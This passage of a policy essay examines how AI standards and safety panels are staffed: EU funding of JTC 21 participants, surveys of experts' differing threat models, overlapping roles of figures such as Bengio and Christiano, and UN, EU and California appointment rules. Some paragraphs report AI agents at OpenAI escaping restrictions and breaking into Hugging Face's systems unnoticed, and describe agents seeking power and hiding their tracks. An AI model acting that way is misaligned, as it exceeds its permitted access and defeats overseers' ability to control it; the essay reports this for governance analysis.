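Outside approval, lotteries, term limits and rules against members choosing themselves all weaken sitting members' control over who comes next. They don't address unequal resources, such as when a trade union can't pay for a second expert. The simplest remedy for that is to pay for the missing people to take part.

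The EU already funds four organisations that take part in JTC 21. On average, it gives the consumer organisation about €1.4 million a year, the small-business one €1.65 million, the environmental one €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000. This money has to cover all their work on European standards, from toys to lifts, not just AI. The four organisations can speak and comment at JTC 21, but only national bodies can vote. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still make it hard for them to contribute.

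A limit on how many seats one employer's staff can hold, like the IETF's, would address the case of the seven colleagues from seven countries. But JTC 21 couldn't apply such a limit at present because, according to the Commission, its internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Members would first have to disclose their employers, and consultants would have to disclose their clients.

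Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with their knowledge. That is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but a weak one against publishing who they are. On disclosure, the Commission says only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

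According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, want the European Commission to take charge of standards for digital products that cause serious political disagreement, and to issue them as "common specifications". The AI Act allows this, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do it unless the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. The change would make an accountable public body responsible for the text, but companies would still have more staff than anyone else to send to the Commission's consultations.

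## Do AI safety experts belong to one school of thought?

AI safety experts do not all belong to one school of thought. They worry about very different dangers, and in the two newest large surveys no single danger was a leading concern for as many as three in ten of them. The people with the most influential seats may still come from a narrower group, because a few well-known researchers appear on several bodies. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, have warned that people could lose control of AI systems.

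### Six views of the danger

The best-known threat model in AI safety is loss of control. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describes how this could happen quickly. Once AI systems can do AI research, every improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which make further improvements. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, that Christiano fears this training could lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks.

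The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. He argues that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, even while it rewrites itself, and that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from an existential one.

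People who worry most about misuse don't need to assume that AI systems have aims of their own. One researcher surveyed for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) was not at all worried about a rogue superintelligence, but feared what criminals, armies and profit-hungry companies would do with much stupider systems.

Others expect harm to build up gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't withstand a shock. In the accumulative case, no single company or system would be clearly to blame. A respondent in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave examples of such smaller harms: fake news undermines a common view of the world, automation increases inequality, and autonomous weapons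 lead to more military confrontation.

A fourth group fears that AI will concentrate power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that economies and states have always needed people's work and consent. Workers could strike and voters could refuse their support, but these threats lose force if AI can replace the people who make them. Solving the control problem would not reduce this risk and might increase it, since a perfectly obedient system does whatever its owner wants.

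AI ethics researchers concentrate on harms that particular groups already suffer. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from such problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They contrast it with the other side's complaint that engineers cannot act on calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" because these are too vague.

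Finally, some experts think the catastrophic risks are overstated. Yann LeCun, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his view, expects countermeasures to keep up with attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. If somebody uses an AI system to manipulate people, he expects the targets' own AI assistants to block the messages, much as a spam filter does. He also expects new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. Other sceptics doubted that AI would become so capable. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists, though systems have improved a great deal since that survey.

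Many people hold several of these views at once, but a panel can easily lose one of them. Without a sceptic, for example, it may have nobody who routinely asks whether a precaution does more harm than good.

### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject among about 102,000 from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as pure safety if it used only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and as pure ethics if it used only ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Fewer than one paper in ten used both kinds of keyword.

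Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. That share rose to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, so the links between the two fields depended on relatively few people.

This looks like strong homophily, but some of it is ordinary division of labour. People who test software for hidden aims have little reason to write papers with people who audit hiring decisions, even if they respect each other. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both sets of keywords, so about half of the regular contributors didn't clearly belong to either camp.

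Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of researchers a chain of up to five co-authorships could connect. Such a chain connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random. But it connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, slightly fewer than between the two fields. This suggests that ethics is a scattered field and not a single rival school.

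Roytburg and Miller think the split has affected policy. They say that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, and cite the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review commissioned by the British government. This claim seems too strong, because Saeri and colleagues describe the same report as covering threats ranging from algorithmic bias to loss of control. Its civil society reviewers also included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. Roytburg and Miller may still be right that the report puts little emphasis on bias and fairness.

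A lot of work called AI safety has nothing to do with extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that causes a program to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

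In their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of engineers who made aircraft and medicines safer, and that the field should welcome people with different motives. But their method favours this result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is a common term in statistics. They also left out most unreviewed work, including discussions on forums such as LessWrong, where many people who worry about loss of control publish. The review shows that several schools do safety research, but not that their researchers read each other's work or that the people who select panels look beyond one school.

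*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), whose title makes the rivalry plain, reports the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. Its authors came from organisations including Mozilla, Hugging Face and the AI Now Institute, as well as Google DeepMind and Meta. If a government advertised for "AI safety experts", this group and Christiano's colleagues could both apply, and they might disagree about what the job involved.

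### What experts say they worry about

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most quoted survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Of these, 1,321 answered one version of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

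Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took an "existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimated how robust its methods were because of misunderstandings. Respondents also worried about risks besides extinction. More than half thought that each of six scenarios, including misinformation and authoritarian control, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

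In mid-2024 O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to choose from lists of possible harms and to answer an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers to the open question concerned existential risk, and another 4% alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by inappropriate use, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks.

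The two surveys are compatible. Grace and colleagues measured how likely people thought a disaster was, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured what came to mind first. Somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance and considers misinformation certain may well name misinformation as their main worry.

If a lottery filled ten panel seats from O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, there would be about a three-in-four chance that nobody chosen had existential risk as their main worry. Choosing a safety panel by lottery from AI researchers in general could therefore leave out people focused on the threat that many such panels exist to examine.

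Saeri and colleagues ran the newest of these surveys between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

The participants do not look like a single school of thought. They each chose their three main concerns from a list of 24 risks, so if they had picked at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of the answers. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in 26.8%, only about twice that rate. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation with 22.1%.

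The Delphi participants also differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one within five years without new safeguards. But Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions, far short of extinction. Participants rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may choose to specialise in the risks that frighten them.

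None of these surveys reached most of the people it was meant to represent:

| Survey | When | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | About 14% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | About 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 | 20% of tracked invitations |

People who choose to answer a survey or volunteer for a panel may differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before a public event at Harvard on the subject, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe loss of power at between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried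 already.

### Why they disagree

Experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, often called P(doom), cover almost the whole possible range. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating it, and that people don't agree on what counts as doom.

Field found two clusters of beliefs among AI experts. The first group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that the catastrophic risks are exaggerated. The second sees advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

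The safety researchers in Field's survey were much closer to the second view. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel of only safety researchers might treat as settled a question that divides the wider profession. However, the sample included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, and most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

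Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. About 63% of respondents knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew the term were less likely to think people overstate the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

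Field gave the respondents short passages to read, including warnings from well-known authors, but the respondents' opinions hardly changed. A few pages are a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. The most worried respondents also had a gap in their knowledge, since they knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

Koçak and colleagues studied experts' public statements to find out why they disagree. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasons given for them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They then compared optimists with pessimists to see whether the two groups differed about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values.

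On existential risk, 82% of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments directly contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI could do at the time, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from a failure.

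This is fairly encouraging, because new evidence can in principle settle a disagreement about causes, though it may take a long time. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts held structured discussions of AI risk for months and hardly moved closer together. Guests on one podcast are also not a fair sample of the field, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

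The division between safety and ethics researchers seems to be about priorities. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. More data will not settle how a panel should weigh a small chance of disaster for everyone against certain harm to a few. A panel therefore needs people who make different predictions, and also people who would set different priorities even if they agreed on every prediction.

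### Money and community ties

Some critics think that funding and friendships have shaped what counts as AI safety research. In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one community. They examined the community's careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce each other. A student might discover the field through a careers adviser, learn its vocabulary on a forum, win a prize and then receive a grant, meeting the same circle of people at every stage.

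Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk, criticised their field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its dominant approach depends on moral views that few people share, such as that failing to reach a technologically advanced future would itself be a catastrophe. They also said that some senior colleagues had tried to discourage publication, partly out of fear of losing funding. If that is right, the published literature understates the amount of disagreement.

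Money can explain why people study a question without making their answer wrong. Concern about catastrophe also extends well beyond this community, since Grace and colleagues found their survey respondents through AI conferences and journals, not safety organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The sceptics' preferred evidence, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, also had a philanthropic funder. Its main funder was Schmidt Sciences, which a former head of Google co-founded.

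Funding has also become more varied. A bank paid for Saeri and colleagues' study. Britain's Alignment Project, which supports research on controlling AI systems, had raised £27 million from government, industry and philanthropists by February 2026, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026).

The criticism is more convincing when it concerns which questions researchers study than when it concerns their answers. A funder who fears loss of control will naturally pay for tests of whether AI systems deceive people. Even if every researcher reports the results honestly, there will be hundreds of papers on deception and very few on how societies become dependent on AI. If a government later looks for people with a strong record in AI safety, its candidate pool will depend on which grants people received years earlier, and this can happen under any appointment rule.

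Field's survey shows how small the AI safety community can be. The fellowship that funded the survey also supplied most of the safety researchers in it. Field discloses this, and there is no sign that it distorted the results.

### The same people on several bodies

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, holds unusually many official roles. Kahl traced them through British government notices and ministers' answers in the House of Lords. As chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio had authority over its scope and the choice of its writers. Kahl found no term for him as chair after 31 March 2026. Bengio also sits on the European Union's scientific panel, co-chairs the United Nations' panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute.

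Some of Bengio's British roles involve money for organisations he founded. In April 2025 the government announced that it would give Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, a £720,000 contract without competition. It cited "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". As chair, Bengio needed writers and researchers who answered to him, and Mila could employ them. The report lists staff from Mila and Britain's AI Safety Institute in its secretariat.

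In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project. The project later awarded up to £697,756 to research he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no part in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about which interests the board's members had declared. Kahl makes no accusation against Bengio, but argues that each institution can follow its own rules without anybody checking how his roles affect each other.

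Christiano, by contrast, has held his roles one after another. He left OpenAI in 2021 and later moved from Anthropic's trust to the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation confirmed that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and would be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business. He has therefore had a part in overseeing two rival companies and in the government's testing of AI models.

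Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation, which is a worry about capture. The choice of director is more relevant to whether experts are like-minded. OpenAI's Foundation chooses its own directors, and it chose Christiano, who says that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

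This appointment shows that self-selecting boards don't always avoid critics, although a company may want a critic on the inside, where he has a stake in its success. It gives OpenAI's board a specialist in loss of control, which may widen the range of views on that board. But Anthropic's trust and the US government had already turned to the same man, so the range of views across these bodies may narrow.

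The overlap between two panels can indicate how small a pool the selectors are using. If two panels of 40 drew their members at random from the same 1,600 people, they would share one member on average. If they drew from only 200 people, they would share eight. A large overlap would therefore suggest a small pool, but it wouldn't show whether few people are qualified or the selectors all want the same kind of person.

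There seem to be plenty of people with relevant qualifications. Roytburg and Miller counted 1,233 authors with two or more papers purely on safety, and Kahl notes that more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN panel. But hardly anyone besides Christiano has built AI systems at a leading company, founded an organisation to test them and worked on testing for a government, so the shortage is probably real for jobs that need all three.

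Fame may also explain why the same people sit on several bodies. When Britain appointed Bengio to chair the report, it listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. Kahl relates this to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how recognition leads to more recognition. Officials who can't judge the research may rely on earlier officials' choices, so several appointments may reflect only one or two independent judgments of a person. One could test these explanations by listing everyone who sits on two or more bodies and comparing their published threat models. If a shortage of experts were the main cause, those people should disagree about as much as the wider field does.

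Whatever the cause, having the same people involved makes agreement between bodies less informative. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng, for example, helped write the first *International AI Safety Report* and took part in Saeri and colleagues' study. Two people among 272 make little difference to a survey, but a chair who decides what a report covers has much more influence. If two panels with the same chair reach the same conclusion, it shouldn't count as two separate findings.

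### When a minority view gains ground

The fear of losing control of AI was a minority view for many years, and most leading researchers, including Bengio, gave it little attention. Bengio changed his mind in early 2023 because of what new chatbots could do. That May, he and Hinton signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If experts now agree more than they did, they may simply have responded to evidence.

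Bengio's change of mind supports this reading, because he had built his career on making AI more capable and had no obvious reason to want the warnings to be true. Christiano's growing alarm is less surprising, since he had worked on loss of control for years, but he can point to actual incidents. In 2026, according to Сизов, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and got into other computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. Christiano says public data on such incidents suggest that agents undermining human control is no longer just a theoretical possibility. A sceptic could answer that people discovered these failures and can fix their causes, which is how LeCun expects AI to become safer.

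The wider profession changed its views much less than its most famous members did, at least at first. In Grace's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the same 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, even though ChatGPT was released between the last two. LeCun had seen the same systems as Bengio and remained unconvinced. Researchers could therefore interpret the evidence up to 2023 in more than one way, and a panel full of people who had recently become worried would have misrepresented what experts thought.

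The community ties that critics object to also helped people who feared loss of control over AI keep working on the idea while most of the profession ignored it. They had their own donors, forums and research groups. People who now expect harm to accumulate gradually may need similar support for longer, because the evidence for their view will take years to appear.

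## Does appointment by governments do better?

Appointment by governments can bring in people whom a panel's sitting members would not have chosen. It also lets a government replace a whole panel at once, as the American health secretary did with the country's vaccine advisers in 2025. The main public panels on AI are too new to have gone through anything like this. Some of their rules require a mix of nationalities or of men and women, and some exclude people who work for AI companies, but none requires a mix of views about how AI could cause harm.

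### How the advisers got their seats

| Body | Who proposes members | Who appoints them | Main limits on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel (40 members) | The Secretary-General, after an open call | The General Assembly | At most two people per nationality or affiliation; no UN staff |
| EU scientific panel (up to 60) | Experts apply | The European Commission | No employees or contractors of AI providers |
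| Advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | 30 countries and three international organisations | The same countries and organisations | One nominee each |
| California's advisers (4) | The governor | The governor | None announced |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the most formal procedure. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets three-year terms. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests before appointment and throughout their terms. Kahl notes that the UN assessed these disclosures before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, such as having a member withdraw from a decision.

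Three UN bodies screened the applicants, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended forty of them. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Countries voted on all forty names together, which gave each country little control over any one member. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Andrei Neznamov, who works for the Russian bank Sberbank.

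The EU's panel helps the Commission's AI Office enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission appointed the first members in June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. By law, the Commission must aim for a fair mix of men and women and of countries. Members must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and keep the declarations up to date.

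Governments have a formal voice in the *International AI Safety Report*, but its chair, Yoshua Bengio, held much of the real authority. The British government appointed Bengio, and he chose the writers and the senior advisers. The states nominated an advisory panel, whose members are listed in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Kenya sent an official from its technology ministry, Japan sent Sony's chief technology officer, and India sent a professor of computer science. The panel only advises the chair on the report's content.

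Britain assessed conflicts of interest before paying Bengio's institute, Mila, to employ some of the report's staff, but outsiders know little about how it did so. Kahl reports that when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment had taken place.

California's arrangement is the simplest. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom named four people to advise on an executive order about the most powerful AI systems. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes their backgrounds:

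- Jason Goldman led product teams at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first chief digital officer.
- Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment.
- Alondra Nelson once ran the White House science office as acting director.
- Rob Reich is a Stanford professor and a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

Newsom had already chosen the main proposals the four members would consider, including an emergency shutoff for AI models and independent inspectors based inside AI companies. All four praised the order's aims in the announcement. Someone who thinks a shutoff would give false comfort might have been a useful fifth member, but a governor launching a policy has little reason to invite one. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will decide what to do with the advice.

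### Many passports, fewer backgrounds

The UN panel's 40 members come from all five of the UN's regions, and 19 are women. Only two members are American, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that eight hold posts at American universities or have retired from them. A Latvian and a Senegalese computer scientist, for example, both teach at Princeton. As with the climate reports, recruiting from more countries has brought in fewer separate research traditions than the members' nationalities suggest.

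Most of the members are computer scientists or engineers. The exceptions include a philosopher of technology, an expert on children's rights online, a physician and the journalist Maria Ressa. The resolution calls for "an interdisciplinary perspective" but sets no minimum for any discipline and doesn't mention schools of thought.

A quota for opinions would be hard to enforce, because candidates could change their stated views to fit it. Nationality is much easier to check, which may be why governments use it to balance panels even when the panels' most important disagreements have little to do with it.

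### The dispute over government influence

When countries negotiated the UN panel, the bloc of 134 developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which they could give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, who represented the bloc in AI negotiations at the UN, describes both positions in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

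Both sides had reasonable fears. A government with few AI researchers of its own may see a panel of independent scientists as a panel of other countries' scientists. Richer countries could point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary of each report line by line, as a reason to fear government control. Oweke argues that scientists need freedom to report awkward evidence, but that governments may ignore a panel they had no part in.

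The result was closer to what richer countries wanted. Guterres had to give "due consideration" to names from governments but was free to reject them, and neither governments nor the UN approve the panel's findings. The panel's co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one, answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. But governments kept one strong form of control, a review planned for 2027 at which the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues and under what conditions. That is well before the members' terms end in February 2029.

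In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested giving governments a more open role. A council of forty states would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Two-thirds of the council could vote to change the wording of the annual report, and so could remove a finding they disliked. The council could also add footnotes with dissenting opinions, which would show readers where governments disagreed with the scientists but not necessarily where the scientists disagreed with each other.

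The UN's own staff also have influence over the panel. Oweke says governments did not want to leave the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. According to the panel's FAQ page, this office coordinates the secretariat, with people from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The same three bodies screened the candidates for the panel. The secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work, but if these bodies screen candidates again in 2029, members who hope to return will have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

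### Company staff and donors

Oweke points out that four of the forty UN panel members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The members' list includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. According to Oweke, governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from these companies, because industry funds much AI research and so steers it towards commercial uses.

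The EU's rule would have excluded all four, along with their knowledge of how companies build and test AI systems. Without them, a panel has to get that knowledge from company documents or former employees. Four people can't outvote thirty-six, but when a panel looks for wording everyone can accept, a persistent objector has more influence than one vote in forty.

A ban on company staff also does not cover other ties to AI companies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that the Commission will be unable to manage the resulting conflicts of interest on the EU panel. If that is right, a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's donations may be no more independent than that company's employees.

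In July 2026 the UN panel published its preliminary report, which listed its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report did not include the amount or conditions of each contribution, or members' individual declarations of interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

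Two months later, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Byline Times, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Its general defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. Guterres had told members that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep their advice impartial and trusted.

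Some early investors in Anthropic also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI. A panel member funded by one of them might go easy on the company, which would be capture. Or the member might share the donor's view of which dangers matter, which would be homogeneity and could make the member harder on the company. Disclosing the grant would alert readers to both possibilities, but they would have to read the member's work to tell which one applied.

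### What the panels have worried about so far

Tucker and colleagues also complained that the UN panel's preliminary report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered inequality and harms from existing systems in much less depth. They wrote that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt anyone's integrity, but said that readers could not tell whether the ranking of risks came from the evidence or from the panel's membership. The report presented a broad consensus, with only the caveat that "no member endorses every point".

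Other threat models also appear in it. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* quotes the panel's warning that countries relying on foreign AI models might lose practical control over standards and safeguards. The co-chairs' statements also differ in emphasis. Bengio spoke of deceptive AI and malicious users, while Ressa spoke of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species".

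The report's definition of AI may have narrowed it more than any choice of topics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the definition back through the EU's AI Act to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and argues that successive versions have obscured the role of the people who design and train AI systems. Someone who thinks companies' decisions are the main danger would therefore start at a disadvantage. The panel had not overlooked that idea entirely, since Salvaggio also quotes a sentence in the report that blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. But the panel inherited its definition from earlier bodies, and a new appointment procedure does not prevent that.

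The panel devoted its first short brief to loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The announcement also gives a more ordinary explanation, that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and calls this the immediate lesson. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, so a sceptic could find part of their own view in it.

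The EU panel took up the same subject, contributing questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, including every case in which a model had escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in November 2026 the panel discussed work on evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. A gradual handover of decisions to AI might fit under "socio-technical risks", but it is not listed separately. Members can suggest other topics and discuss them with the AI Office, which also tells them where it needs scientific help.

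California's advisers, too, will consider whether companies should report loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. So governments have not excluded this threat model, even though only 4% of AI researchers' answers about their greatest worry concerned alignment and control in O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey. But the three bodies were reacting to the same events, and Bengio is a member of two of them. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, is also on the UN panel.

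### Seventeen dismissals in one day

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the American government on who should receive which vaccines, and its advice affects which vaccines insurers pay for. The health secretary appoints its members. They normally serve overlapping four-year terms so that no new secretary can quickly fill the committee with allies.

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all seventeen members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccines, said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp. He also said that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Overlapping terms slow down an appointing authority only if it cannot dismiss members early.

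Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or COVID-19 policy. At its first meeting, the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that vaccine critics had opposed for decades. In December 2025 it voted 8–3 to stop recommending that every baby whose mother tests negative for hepatitis B be vaccinated against it at birth. Cody Meissner, a paediatrician Kennedy had appointed, was among the three who voted against, so hand-picked members did not always agree. The following month the government cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, without a committee vote.

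Kennedy's complaint resembled the usual one about self-perpetuating committees, that insiders with shared assumptions and ties to industry approve each other's work. Whether or not he was right, dismissing everyone removed most of the people who could have explained why the earlier advice was sound, and it did not produce a committee in which both sides had to answer each other.

Outside bodies limited the damage. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending the longer list of vaccines, and several states formed alliances to issue their own advice. They could do this because thousands of doctors know the evidence on vaccines and much of it is public. If a government dismissed a panel with confidential access to an AI company's models, the former members could still publish their opinions, but they could no longer see the evidence.

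AI advisers have already lost their posts in the same way. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025, under a new president, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including this board's.

### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

The governors of the US Federal Reserve have much stronger protection than the vaccine advisers had. They serve staggered terms of up to fourteen years, and the president may remove them only "for cause", which courts have traditionally taken to mean something worse than a policy disagreement.

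In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, announced he was removing one of the governors, Lisa Cook. He cited an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. Cook sued, and the lower courts let her stay in office. In October the Supreme Court declined to remove her before hearing the case in January 2026, so she kept voting on interest rates for months after Trump's announcement.

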